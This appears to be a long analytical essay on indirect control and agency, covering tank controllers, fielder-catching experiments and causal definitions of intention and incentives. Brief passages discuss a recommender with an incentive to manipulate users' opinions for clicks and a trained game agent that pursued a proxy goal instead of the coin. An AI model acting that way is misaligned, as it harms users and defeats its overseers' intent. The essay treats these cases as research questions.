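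W = u + d

T = W − f

The owners want T to be 60. Throughout training, f was 5. Three controllers have learned to produce the right result:

- Controller A holds the wall at 65. It is the wall-holding controller.
- Controller B also reads a flow meter, whose reading m should equal f, and it holds W − m at 60. It is an estimating controller.
- Controller C fixes u at 65. It is the fixed-heating controller.

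The core temperatures in training and in three tests are as follows.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: d = 0, f = 5, meter correct | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cold room: d = −10, f = 5, meter correct | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Faster stream: d = 0, f = 12, meter correct | 53 | 60 | 53 |
| Faulty meter: d = 0, f = 5, m = 12 | 60 | 67 | 60 |

The cold room distinguishes controller C from A and B, because C does not respond when the wall cools. The test cannot distinguish A from B, because the cold lowers the wall and core temperatures by the same amount. While the meter reads 5, holding W − m at 60 also holds W at 65, so both controllers raise u to 75. They would match at any other room temperature too, however many trials were run. In Joseph's terms, the heater and the room affect the proxy and the target in the same proportions.

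The faster stream is a separating situation for the wall and the core. Controller A leaves the wall at 65, where its reading shows no error, and the core falls to 53. Controller B heats the wall to 72 and keeps the core at 60. But A and C give the same result because nothing has disturbed the wall. An investigator needs both the cold room and the faster stream to tell all three controllers apart.

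With the faulty meter, only B gets the core temperature wrong. A and C do not use the meter, so they carry on as before. B overheats the core by 7 degrees, exactly the error in the meter, because it supplies the heat that would have been right if the stream had really sped up. This failure is informative, even though B would rank last if the controllers were graded by core temperature.

### The objection that B controls only its signals

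B receives the same readings from the faulty meter as from the faster stream, and it raises u to 72 in both cases. A sceptic could therefore argue that B does not control the core temperature. B keeps W − m at 60 in every row of the table, but the core temperature stays at 60 only in the rows where m equals f. By the standards of the disturbance test, the controlled variable is W − m, a combination of two sensed signals. On this view, B keeps the core at 60 as a side effect, just as A does, but uses a better proxy.

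How B is built need not count against this view. One version of B could subtract m from W and compare the result with 60. Another could add m to 60 and use the sum as a reference value for the wall. The second version never calculates the core temperature but behaves exactly like the first. Whether a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls is a separate question.

Hori and colleagues give the objection mathematical support. They consider linear systems that have settled after a disturbance. If such a system has at least as many independent measurements as it has disturbances and controller inputs combined, a controller can keep the target exactly where it should be by holding a certain weighted sum of the measurements constant. They then show that this sum is "identical to the estimated primary output found with inferential control".

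The tank illustrates why. It has one input, u, and two disturbances, d and f, and an engineer can measure u, W and m. To estimate the core temperature, she would first infer the disturbances, as d = W − u and f = m. She would then put them into the equation for the core:

T = u + d − f = u + (W − u) − m = W − m

The heating cancels out, leaving the combination that B holds steady. An engineer trying to estimate the core would build the same controller as one looking for a good proxy. The result covers only settled systems, but the objection also applies to estimators that work over time, like the one for the car, because they too are just rules for combining past readings and actions.

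#### How widely the combination tracks the target

A defender of B can point out that W − m corresponds to a core at 60 under more conditions than A's wall temperature or C's fixed heating. Controller C's heating corresponds to a core at 60 only when f − d is 5, so a change in either d or f alone breaks the match. Controller A's wall temperature corresponds to a core at 60 for every d, but only when f is 5. Controller B's combination does so for every d and f, as long as the meter is correct.

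This ranks the controllers but does not mark a point where a side effect becomes control. If a chemical reaction began to warm the core by h degrees, the core would settle at 60 + h even under B, and B would need another measurement to correct this. Skogestad notes in his 2003 paper that the series of added measurements has no end. Every measurement has an error, which acts as another disturbance and would take another measurement to remove.

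A controller that senses its target has the same problem. If its thermometer in the core read 3 degrees too high, it would hold the reading at 60 and the core at 57. So if B controls only W − m, this controller controls only a thermometer reading. Powers would have accepted that, since he thought all control is control of perceptions. But the objection then applies to every controller, so it gives no reason to group B with A rather than with the controller that senses the core.

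The ranking also depends on which disturbances and failures are common. In a plant where the stream never changes but flow meters often fail, A would keep the core closer to 60 than B. Joseph notes that extra measurements give a controller more information about disturbances but also expose it to more sensor failures. A claim about how widely a controller tracks its target is therefore incomplete without a list of the disturbances it covers.

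#### Losing a signal

Another way to answer the objection is to cut off one of the signals. If the meter fails and reads 0, B holds the wall at 60 and the core drops to 55. B has no other information about the stream, so the deflationary description is accurate in this case.

Suppose a more capable controller can also read how much power the pump behind the stream is using, and switches to this reading when the meter fails. It keeps the wall at 65 and the core at 60. W − m jumps to 65 and stays there, so it can no longer be the controlled variable, but the core temperature passes the test.

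The sceptic can reply with a longer formula, in which the controller holds W − m while the meter works and otherwise holds W minus a figure based on the pump's power. This formula is correct, but it has to be extended for every new source the controller turns out to use, and these sources have nothing in common except that each one tracks the core. The description "it keeps the core at 60 with whatever signals it has" is shorter, and it also lets us predict what will happen when another source replaces the pump. That prediction is most useful when nobody has built or trained in the particular switch, because a designer who added a single backup sensor would have made a controller that passes this test once and fails the next time.

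An estimator's model can also fill in for a missing signal, though usually not for long. After its instrument failed, the car's estimator could keep predicting positions accurately until the car braked. From then on, like Chen's uncorrected estimator, it would have no measurements to correct its errors. Success immediately after a signal disappears is therefore weaker evidence of control than success after further disturbances.

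#### Correcting a mistaken estimate

A controller's response to evidence that its estimate is wrong can also count against the deflationary view. Joseph reports a simulation of a process that pulls fibres and resin through a heated die, where the resin hardens. The target variable is how far the resin has hardened at the exit, which the controller infers from the heaters' power draw instead of measuring it continuously. Joseph built the estimator using disturbances that affect the resin early in the process, then introduced one that affects it only late, by raising a reaction rate by 25%. The controller mostly recovered but left a lasting error. A single measurement of the hardened resin, 1,000 seconds into the run, was enough to correct this error.

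The tank's owners could do the same by lowering a thermometer into the core once. With the faulty meter, B would keep the core at 67. If B used the thermometer's reading to correct the meter by subtracting 7, the core would return to 60 and stay there even if the stream later sped up, as long as the meter's error stayed the same.

Controller A could also benefit from a core reading. After the stream sped up, a reading of 53 would justify raising the wall's reference value from 65 to 72. Engineers call it cascade control when one loop adjusts another loop's reference value in this way. But this correction would work for only one flow. When the stream slowed down again, the core would rise to 67 and A would need a new reading, whereas a single correction fixes B for every flow.

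The sceptic can rightly reply that subtracting 7 from the meter is the same as lowering the reference value for W − m from 60 to 53, so B's correction can also be read as a change of reference value. The sceptic can also rightly reply that an agent that sometimes receives a reading from the core sometimes senses its target. An agent that gets no evidence about the target, even indirect evidence, cannot correct itself in this way.

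Even so, the response to a core reading distinguishes some controllers that otherwise behave alike. A controller that only held W − m at 60 would ignore the reading, because both of its own signals would be unchanged. If a controller changes its heating in the direction that brings the core back, an error in the core is affecting its behaviour even while W − m is on target. The deflationary description cannot explain this without including the core reading.

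#### Kind or degree

A and B differ in degree. Each holds a function of its signals constant, but B's function tracks the core through more kinds of change. A controller that can replace a dead meter or correct a faulty one tracks the core through still more, including failures of the signals it normally relies on. A sufficiently long function of all its past signals would still describe such a controller, although it can look different in kind because no simple combination of current readings does. The same is true of a person who watches a core thermometer and adjusts the heater.

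A system can therefore control a variable that it does not sense, though no more accurately than its signals and model allow it to track that variable. A claim that a system controls such a variable should name the disturbances that the system counteracts. Controller B controls the core temperature against changes in the room and in the stream, but not against errors in its meter. Controller A controls it only against changes in the room, and only while the stream stays as it was in training.

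## A tested case: how a fielder reaches the landing point of a ball

A baseball outfielder can start running while a fly ball is still climbing and reach the landing point just as the ball comes down. Nothing in view marks that point before the ball lands. The fielder might estimate where it is and run there, which would be inferential control. Or the fielder might run so as to keep some visible quantity steady and reach the point as a result, which would be indirect control. Psychologists have tested these possibilities on people for decades.

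### The rival accounts

*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the initial hypothesis that the fielder predicts where the ball will land. On this account, the fielder sees the ball's early direction, speed and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, runs to the predicted place and waits. In another version, the fielder keeps revising the prediction while running.

In 1968, Seville Chapman proposed an alternative based on the elevation angle, which is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. In his proposal, the fielder runs so that the tangent rises at a constant rate, backing up if the rise speeds up and coming forward if it slows down. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.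 It applies to balls hit straight at the fielder. For other balls, psychologists usually add a second rule, such as keeping the ball in a constant compass direction.

In 1995, Michael McBeath and two colleagues suggested that a single rule could cover both directions. The fielder runs so that the ball's image moves along a straight line, which means keeping the tangent of the ball's elevation angle proportional to the tangent of its sideways angle from home plate. The rule doesn't help when the ball is hit straight at the fielder, because the image then moves straight up and down wherever the fielder runs.

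Marken, whose tests for controlled variables appeared earlier, thinks the fielder controls optical velocity. In his account, the fielder keeps the ball's image rising at one particular speed, which is the reference value.

### Why a constant rate leads to the ball

Suppose that a ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye level with upward speed v and horizontal speed w, and meets no air resistance. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height above eye level after t seconds is

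y = vt − gt²/2

The ball returns to eye level at time T = 2v/g, so y also equals (g/2) × t × (T − t). For an observer standing where it comes down, the horizontal distance to the ball is w(T − t). Dividing height by distance gives

tangent of elevation = (g/2) × t × (T − t) / w(T − t) = gt/2w

The remaining time cancels, and the tangent rises at the constant rate g/2w. From anywhere else along the ball's line of flight it does not. With v at 20 metres per second, w at 10 and g rounded to 10, the ball lands after 4 seconds, 40 metres from the bat. Three motionless observers would see these tangents:

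| Observer's distance from the bat | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | The rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, at the landing point | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | is steady |
| 50 m, too deep | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 | slows down |
| 35 m, too shallow | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 | speeds up |

If a fielder runs so that the tangent always equals kt, for some constant k, the distance between the fielder and the point beneath the ball is y/kt, or g(T − t)/2k, which reaches zero exactly when the ball lands. The fielder's starting position determines k. A fielder who starts 50 metres out has a k of 0.4 and must run forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second, reaching 47.5, 45, 42.5 and 40 metres after each successive second. The rule contains no landing point, flight time or value for gravity.

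The same algebra shows that the rule is stricter than necessary. The ball's height is zero when it lands, so if the tangent is still positive and finite, the fielder's distance from the ball must also be zero. Any way of running that keeps the tangent positive and finite until then brings the fielder to the ball, with or without air resistance, provided the fielder can run fast enough. The advantage of holding the rate constant is that, for an ideal ball, the fielder only needs to run at a steady speed.

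### Changing the ball's flight

All these accounts predict successful catches along similar paths, so watching ordinary catches cannot show which is right. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) tested them by changing the vertical motion of virtual balls in mid-flight, so that some followed physically impossible paths. According to Brown University, where they did the work, eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and ran freely in a 40-by-40-foot space while the researchers tracked their heads and gloves. The players moved forward or backward as they would if they were cancelling the ball's optical acceleration. The results did not fit the straight-path account or the prediction account.

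In the example above, if gravity halved as the ball reached its highest point, the ball would land about 48 metres out instead of 40. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the early flight would be waiting at 40 metres, while one who was cancelling acceleration would start backing up as soon as the fall looked wrong. But a fielder who kept revising the prediction would back up too, so this comparison can't justify Brown University's announcement that prediction "has little to do with catching a fly ball".

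Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) built a model of this more flexible fielder in *The predictive outfielder*. The model estimates the remaining flight time and the landing position from the ball's apparent size and movement and from assumed values for its real size and gravity. It updates both estimates as the fielder moves. They say that in conditions like those of Fink and colleagues the model is almost indistinguishable from cancelling. Their claim is harder to assess for the impossible balls, since a model that assumes gravity should make errors when the ball stops moving as it would under gravity.

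To separate the two, the experiment varied gravity. Twelve people chased virtual footballs launched from 40 metres away, which always landed 3 metres from where the person started. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball's size varied by the same proportions. Each person made 900 attempts, and the analysis covered 11 people because one had poor eye-tracking data. Flight times came from the same range at every gravity. This makes gravity a good disturbance because, in the algebra above, stronger gravity raises k in proportion if the flight time stays the same, so a perfect canceller would run the same path to a ball hit straight at them whatever the gravity.

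Under stronger gravity, the participants' paths bent further away from the ball's line of flight when they ran forward. A simulated canceller, fitted to the runs under normal gravity, erred in the opposite direction. The predictive model matched the participants best when its assumed gravity was a mix of about 19% normal gravity and 81% the simulated value. It had one more adjustable parameter than the canceller, but adding parameters to the canceller did not make it fit as well.

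This result is evidence against cancelling, at least for people making short runs without feedback. It is weaker evidence for prediction, because Marken's account might also explain it. Stronger gravity makes the ball's image rise faster, so a fielder who kept the image's speed at a value suited to normal gravity would back away to slow it down. Aguado and López-Moliner did not simulate such a fielder.

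They also made the ball vanish after 90% of its flight and asked participants to press a button when they thought it had returned to eye level. People pressed later under stronger gravity and earlier for larger balls, as they would if they partly expected normal gravity and a normal-sized football. These timings fitted an assumption of about 50% normal gravity, not 19%. The task shows that people can predict when they have to, but it does not settle what guides their running, since people may well use different methods for different purposes. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) concluded that people do not use optical acceleration to judge whether they can catch a ball.

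### Which optical quantity?

Balls that nobody could catch can help identify which visual quantity fielders control, if they control one, because successful catches leave few traces of the errors a fielder corrects. Supporters of the straight-path account had published four examples of balls that fell out of reach behind the fielder. In *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted three of them, leaving out one that had passed well to the side. On the straight-path account, the image of such a ball should curve upward, and the fielder should respond by running back. All three images curved downward, so a fielder using this strategy would have run forward. The tangent of the elevation angle accelerated in all three, so a fielder using Chapman's rule would have correctly run back.

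These cases show that a curved image is a poor guide, but they don't show that the fielders were using Chapman's rule. The tangent rises at an increasing rate for anyone standing too close to the bat, such as the observer at 35 metres, whatever that person is trying to do.

Marken's disagreement with Chapman is subtler because optical velocity and optical acceleration are so closely related. Mindreadings' *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models* lets users run a simulated fielder that controls either one. When the fielder controls velocity, acceleration stays near zero as a side effect. When it controls acceleration, velocity stays fairly constant as a side effect, but can settle at an unsuitable value or creep upward, and the fielder misses many balls that the velocity controller catches. According to the demonstration, this is because a catch requires one particular velocity. The algebra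 does not support this, since any constant positive k works for a runner of unlimited speed. The simulation may still show a real weakness in controllers that let small errors accumulate.

A better comparison would start fielders at different depths for the same ball. In the example, fielders who cancelled acceleration would see the tangent rise at 0.67 per second from 30 metres and 0.4 per second from 50 metres. Fielders who shared a reference value for the tangent's rate of rise would both bring it toward that value.

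### Pop-ups and characteristic errors

Professional infielders sometimes stagger about under pop-ups, very high balls that look easy to catch. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, traced this to the ball's spin. A bat that strikes well below the centre of the ball sends it up steeply with heavy backspin, which makes the air push the ball at right angles to its path. This push is called the Magnus force. On an ordinary fly ball, air resistance outweighs the horizontal part of the force, so the ball keeps losing forward speed. On a pop-up, the force is stronger. It slows the ball's forward movement on the way up and speeds it up again on the way down, so the path can have a sharp point at the top or even a loop.

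They then simulated an infielder who starts about 100 feet from home plate and cancels optical acceleration throughout. The result depended on how far below centre the bat had struck:

- At 1.5 inches, the fielder goes back almost to the right place, then runs forward, and has to go back again at the end.
- At 1.6 inches, the fielder runs too far forward and lurches backward in the final second.
- At 1.7 inches, the ball makes a complete loop, yet the fielder's run is fairly smooth, with a small overshoot and a step back.

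The strangest flight causes less trouble than the other two because the ball lands well in front of the fielder, who has to run forward most of the time anyway. Former major-league infielders told the researchers that the hardest pop-ups land 100 to 130 feet from home plate, close to where the simulated fielder starts.

Errors like these help identify the fielder's method because they depend on it. This fielder makes the same mistake each time the same ball comes down, whereas a careless one would miss in all directions. Similarly, controller B's overheating of the tank showed that it relied on the flow meter.

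The evidence from pop-ups is limited. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the study as confirming that fielders cancel optical acceleration even under pop-ups, but the study compared simulated runs with what players and spectators generally report, not with measured runs. It also did not simulate a fielder who predicts where the ball will land. If that fielder expected an ordinary flight, they would see the 1.6-inch ball losing forward speed, expect it to land short, and also run in too far. The reversal alone therefore shows that fielders rely on balls behaving normally, but not which method they use. To identify the method, researchers would need to compare the timing and size of the reversal with the runs that each method produces.

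### Simulated and trained catchers

Researchers know how a simulated catcher reaches the ball because they built it. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a catcher with an internal model of the ball's flight and a Kalman filter that estimated the ball's position and speed. At every moment, the catcher planned a run that would end close to the ball with little effort and little uncertainty, took the first step, and planned again. Its acceleration and top speed came from Usain Bolt's sprint data, and it ran more slowly backward than forward.

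When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, its runs fitted all the optical rules about as closely as human runs do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the ball's bearing stayed within about 5 degrees, and the image moved in a straight line. Yet the catcher contained none of these rules. A steadily rising tangent, which researchers had taken as evidence of a simple rule, can be a side effect of planning with predictions.

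The rules no longer held when the ball flew too far over the catcher's head to reach while running backward. The catcher then turned away, sprinted, and looked back for the ball later. Belousov and colleagues also varied the catcher's reaction time and how predictable the ball's flight was. The catcher ran straight to the expected landing point when its reactions were slow and the flight was predictable, but kept turning to look when the flight was unpredictable. An observer who saw the catcher only in easy conditions would have had no reason to suspect that it could predict the landing point.

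Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, trained a catcher instead of designing one. Their simulated robot moved along a line and saw the ball through a low-resolution colour camera, against a brick wall. They trained one policy only to be near the ball when it landed. They trained another with an added penalty on how much its internal signals revealed about the positions and speeds of the robot and ball. They hoped that this limit would make it ignore irrelevant details, as a person following a simple visual rule would. The average distances from the ball over 1,000 trials were:

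| Setting | Ordinary policy | Policy with the information limit |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Moderate image noise (0.10) | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| Heavy image noise (0.25) | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| New reddish wall | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |
| Six other new walls | 0.82 to 2.14 m | 0.26 to about 1.66 m |

The last figure is a correction. Pacelli and Majumdar print 0.166 metres for that wall, but the cost they report beside it implies a value ten times as large.

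The limited policy performed worse in training but was much more robust in other conditions, although a change of wallpaper could still make it miss by more than a metre. However, we can't tell from these tests whether either policy was tracking the ball. Every launch was identical, so the ball always landed in the same spot, about half a metre from the middle of the robot's starting range, and only the robot's starting position varied. A policy could have judged its starting position from the look of the wall and driven to the usual spot. Launching the ball at a different speed would have distinguished this strategy from tracking the ball.

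Another of their tasks shows that this can happen. A robot had to stop at a goal between a wall and a pit of lava. The ordinary policy steered by the robot's reported position and often failed when the reports became noisy. The limited policy drove into the wall from wherever it started and then moved a fixed distance to the goal. It hardly used the position reports, so it succeeded equally well when they were very noisy.

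Later work gives further reasons for caution when interpreting paths. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that learns how its target will move, then commits to a whole sequence of movements without looking again. If the reward penalizes only effort and the final distance from the target, the best path leads straight toward where the target will end up. If it also heavily penalizes being far from the target along the way, the best path closes in on the target and stays beside it. This looks like a chase, but the agent planned it in advance and cannot react to anything. Vastola and Rajan also found that agents learn to reach the target long before they refine their route, so the path of a briefly trained agent may partly reflect its random starting settings.

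*Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning (2023)* describes earlier robots that choose the catching point, the arm's position and its path in a single calculation. Their builders can read the predicted catching point directly from the program, which they cannot do with a policy that has learned to turn camera images into movements.

### Designing a test

Before choosing a disturbance, an investigator should turn every rival account into a model that can actually run, including the most capable version of each. Fink and colleagues had a good answer to a fielder who predicts once, and a much weaker one to a fielder who keeps predicting. For a ball hit straight at the fielder, three changes would separate four of the accounts:

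| Account | The ball's fall slows in mid-flight | Gravity is stronger, with the same flight time and landing point | The ball vanishes, then a collision knocks the fielder off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting once | Goes to the old landing point | Errs if expecting normal gravity | Makes up the lost ground |
| Predicting continuously | Adjusts | Errs at first if expecting normal gravity | Makes up the lost ground |
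| Cancelling optical acceleration | Adjusts | Runs the usual path | Cannot correct for the collision |
| Holding optical velocity at a fixed value | Adjusts | Backs away at first | Cannot correct for the collision |

No single column separates all four. The collision matters because a fielder who is cancelling acceleration runs at a steady speed, and could arrive after the ball vanished just by continuing at that speed. The table also applies only to fielders who stick to one method, whereas the catcher that Belousov and colleagues built changed its behaviour with the conditions. An investigator would have to repeat each change with near and distant balls, and with flights that are easy and hard to predict.

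## Intended effects and side effects: the causal definitions

The experiments with altered balls tested what a fielder would do if the world worked differently. Researchers who study causal models have used questions like this to define what it means to aim at a result.

*Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) measures an action's effect by comparing what happened with what normally happens, which it calculates as the average result of all the available actions. The paper explains that a simpler test, which counts any effect that a different action would have changed, is too broad, because an agent doing nothing next to a box would control the box just because it could have pushed it. The paper's comparison identifies what an action contributed, but it doesn't show whether the agent was trying to move the box or knocked it aside on the way to a door. All three tank controllers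 help to determine the core temperature, so defining control as causing an effect doesn't separate them. A definition that does has to consider why they act.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one node directly affects another. The arrows cannot form a loop, and none can leave a utility node.

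*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To allow calculation, every chance and utility node has a function that gives its value from the nodes that point to it and a random input. The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

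The heating and the wall reading affect each other, so the tank takes some adjustment to draw as a causal diagram. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole control rule as a single decision. In the simplified tank, arrows then lead from that decision to the wall temperature, from the wall temperature to the core temperature, and from the core temperature to the reward.

### Incentives to control a variable

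Suppose that an agent could choose how its decision affected a variable X separately from how it affected everything else. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if this choice would matter to the agent's utility. Formally, the incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The right side is the expected utility given pa, what the agent observes when it decides. The left side is the same except that X takes the value it would have had under a decision d. For the recommender, the left side could be the expected clicks on political posts if the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. If the two sides differ, the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. "Control" here means influence that affects utility, with or without a feedback loop.

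A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, such a path leads from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The functions determine whether the incentive exists and how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing this path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts might still change the user's opinions, possibly under every optimal policy, but the changed opinions would no longer affect the utility, so the system would have no incentive to produce them. The definition therefore excludes side effects, which are effects that the agent's utility doesn't depend on, however reliably they occur. For example, the tank's electricity bill is a side effect if the trainers reward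 only the core temperature.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from its current action onward. An agent trained with the new method has an incentive to control only the current state and its rewards, so its action's effects on later states are side effects.

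Suppose the reward in the tank is −(T − 60)², where T is the core temperature. The best heating in training was 65, which gives a reward of 0. If the wall alone responded as though the heating were 70, the core would reach 65 and the reward would fall to −25. So there is an incentive on the wall temperature as well as the core temperature. But this result describes the training problem, so it is the same for all three controllers. If the utility is instead how close the wall is to 65, the core temperature becomes a side effect. The definition correctly separates aims from side effects once the agent's utility is given, but for a trained agent the utility is what the investigator is trying to find out.

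### Intention as the reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by comparing actions. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

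The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it

and if no smaller set would do. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, and would keep the money if any one of these were the only benefit. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out the charity's newsletter, which the donor also receives. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so an agent does not intend an outcome that would have happened by luck whatever it did.

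Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This is also the graphical criterion for an incentive. The definition therefore includes means as well as ends, so a robot sent to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans.

Intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs and utility. Controller A, which holds the tank wall at 65, could aim only for that wall temperature. Or it could aim for a core temperature of 60 and believe the core is always 5 degrees cooler than the wall. It would heat the tank identically in both cases, but it would intend to warm the core only in the second.

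#### Guaranteeing the outcome in the tank

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition that does not require knowing the agent's beliefs or utility. They describe an agent by a function, called a policy oracle, that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each change to the world. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome would change its policy, again using the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that adopts a best policy under every change and prefers one policy to another only for strictly higher utility.

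The tank shows what happens when an agent falls short of this ideal. Suppose that the room becomes 10 degrees colder while the heating is at its training level of 65. Extra equipment could guarantee the wall temperature or the core temperature whatever the controller does. In the simplified tank, the core does not affect the wall, so the controllers would settle at these levels of heating:

| Cold room | A: holds the wall | B: estimates the core | C: fixed heating |
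|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Wall guaranteed at 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Core guaranteed at 60 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

If a change in heating counts as a change of policy, A and B both intend to keep the wall at 65, and C intends nothing. None of the three intends to keep the core at 60. This is surprising for B, which compensates for changes in both the room and the stream. But B cannot discover the guarantee, because its wall thermometer and flow meter read the same with or without it. If B also received a reading from the core and used it to correct its estimate, it would leave the heating at 65. A negative result therefore means little unless the agent could have found out that the outcome was guaranteed.

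Ward and colleagues apply their test to the game-playing agent that ran to the end of a level, where the coin had always been during training. When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. They concede that checking every combination of outcomes is impractical, so the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

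### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how to tell which parts of a system are agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the other way with probability 0.75, choosing left would get the cheese 70% of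 the time, and a mouse that knew this would switch to left.

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every node a second node, called its mechanism, which sets how the first responds to its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing, and the ice's mechanism is the chance of slipping. An arrow from one mechanism to another means changing the first would change the second.

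This can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. A similar experiment could distinguish a heating agent whose goal is a warm core from one whose goal is a warm wall, provided that the agent adapts to changes in its heater. If the wall no longer affected the core, the agent whose goal is a warm core would stop adapting to changes in how the heater warmed the wall, while the other would continue. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of adaptation a "test for goal-directed influence".

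Kenton and colleagues also use it to criticize the redesigned recommender. If engineers train the click model on data from past users, a change in how people react to posts will change the model's predictions, and training will then produce a different recommender. The system as a whole therefore adapts to how its posts influence opinions, even though no path in the original diagram leads through those opinions to the reward. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show whether the model meets this condition.

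The tank's trainers could create the same ambiguity by rewarding the controller for keeping the wall at 65 degrees because they had found that this kept the core at 60. The core temperature would then be a side effect according to the diagram. But if they repeated the measurement for each new tank to choose which wall temperature to reward, the core temperature would still influence how they trained every controller.

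### The frozen-policy difficulty

Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat keeps working as before, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent by their definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the trained policy in general is not, because nobody is updating it any more.

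This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use these definitions to find out what a trained agent is aiming at. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent aims at X only if its policy would change if X were guaranteed or if its actions affected X differently.
2. A trained agent's policy is a rule that turns what it has observed into actions, and this rule stays the same once training ends.
3. So a trained agent, considered by itself, does not aim at anything.
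4. The training process can satisfy the condition, because training in a changed world would produce a different rule.
5. But it would do so whichever rule the original training had produced.
6. So these counterfactuals cannot show whether the trained agent controls X or produces it as a side effect.

The tank illustrates the fifth step. If the trainers replaced the heater with a cooler and trained again with the same reward, they would get a new controller that kept the core at 60. This would be true whether the old controller was A, B or C.

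#### Counting the training process as part of the agent

Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition often applies to the creation process, and consider this an insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly uses Ward's definition to ask whether an algorithm was designed to cause an outcome. This is a sensible way to hold builders responsible, but it does not help the tank's owners, who will not retrain the controller before winter and need to know what their current one will do.

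*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tries to find intention in the trained policy itself. It uses Duff's legal definition, under which a person intends X if they want X, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. An agent rewarded for X in training could plausibly want X, and training made the action more likely because it led to X. The paper concedes that calling this a belief may be a stretch, since such an agent has no model of what its actions do. A more serious problem is that the paper infers what the agent wants from the reward, which would mean that all three tank controllers want the core at 60.

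#### A fixed rule can produce behaviour that adapts

A rule can stay the same while the behaviour it produces changes. Suppose a tank controller always begins by raising the power slightly and checking whether the wall warms or cools, then uses the result to decide which way to correct errors. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, this controller would still work without retraining because its rule covers both cases.

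*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires an agent to adapt when the relationship between its actions and their outcomes changes, which rules out a thermostat. But it counts language models as adaptive because they adjust to the conversation so far, even though their parameters stay the same.

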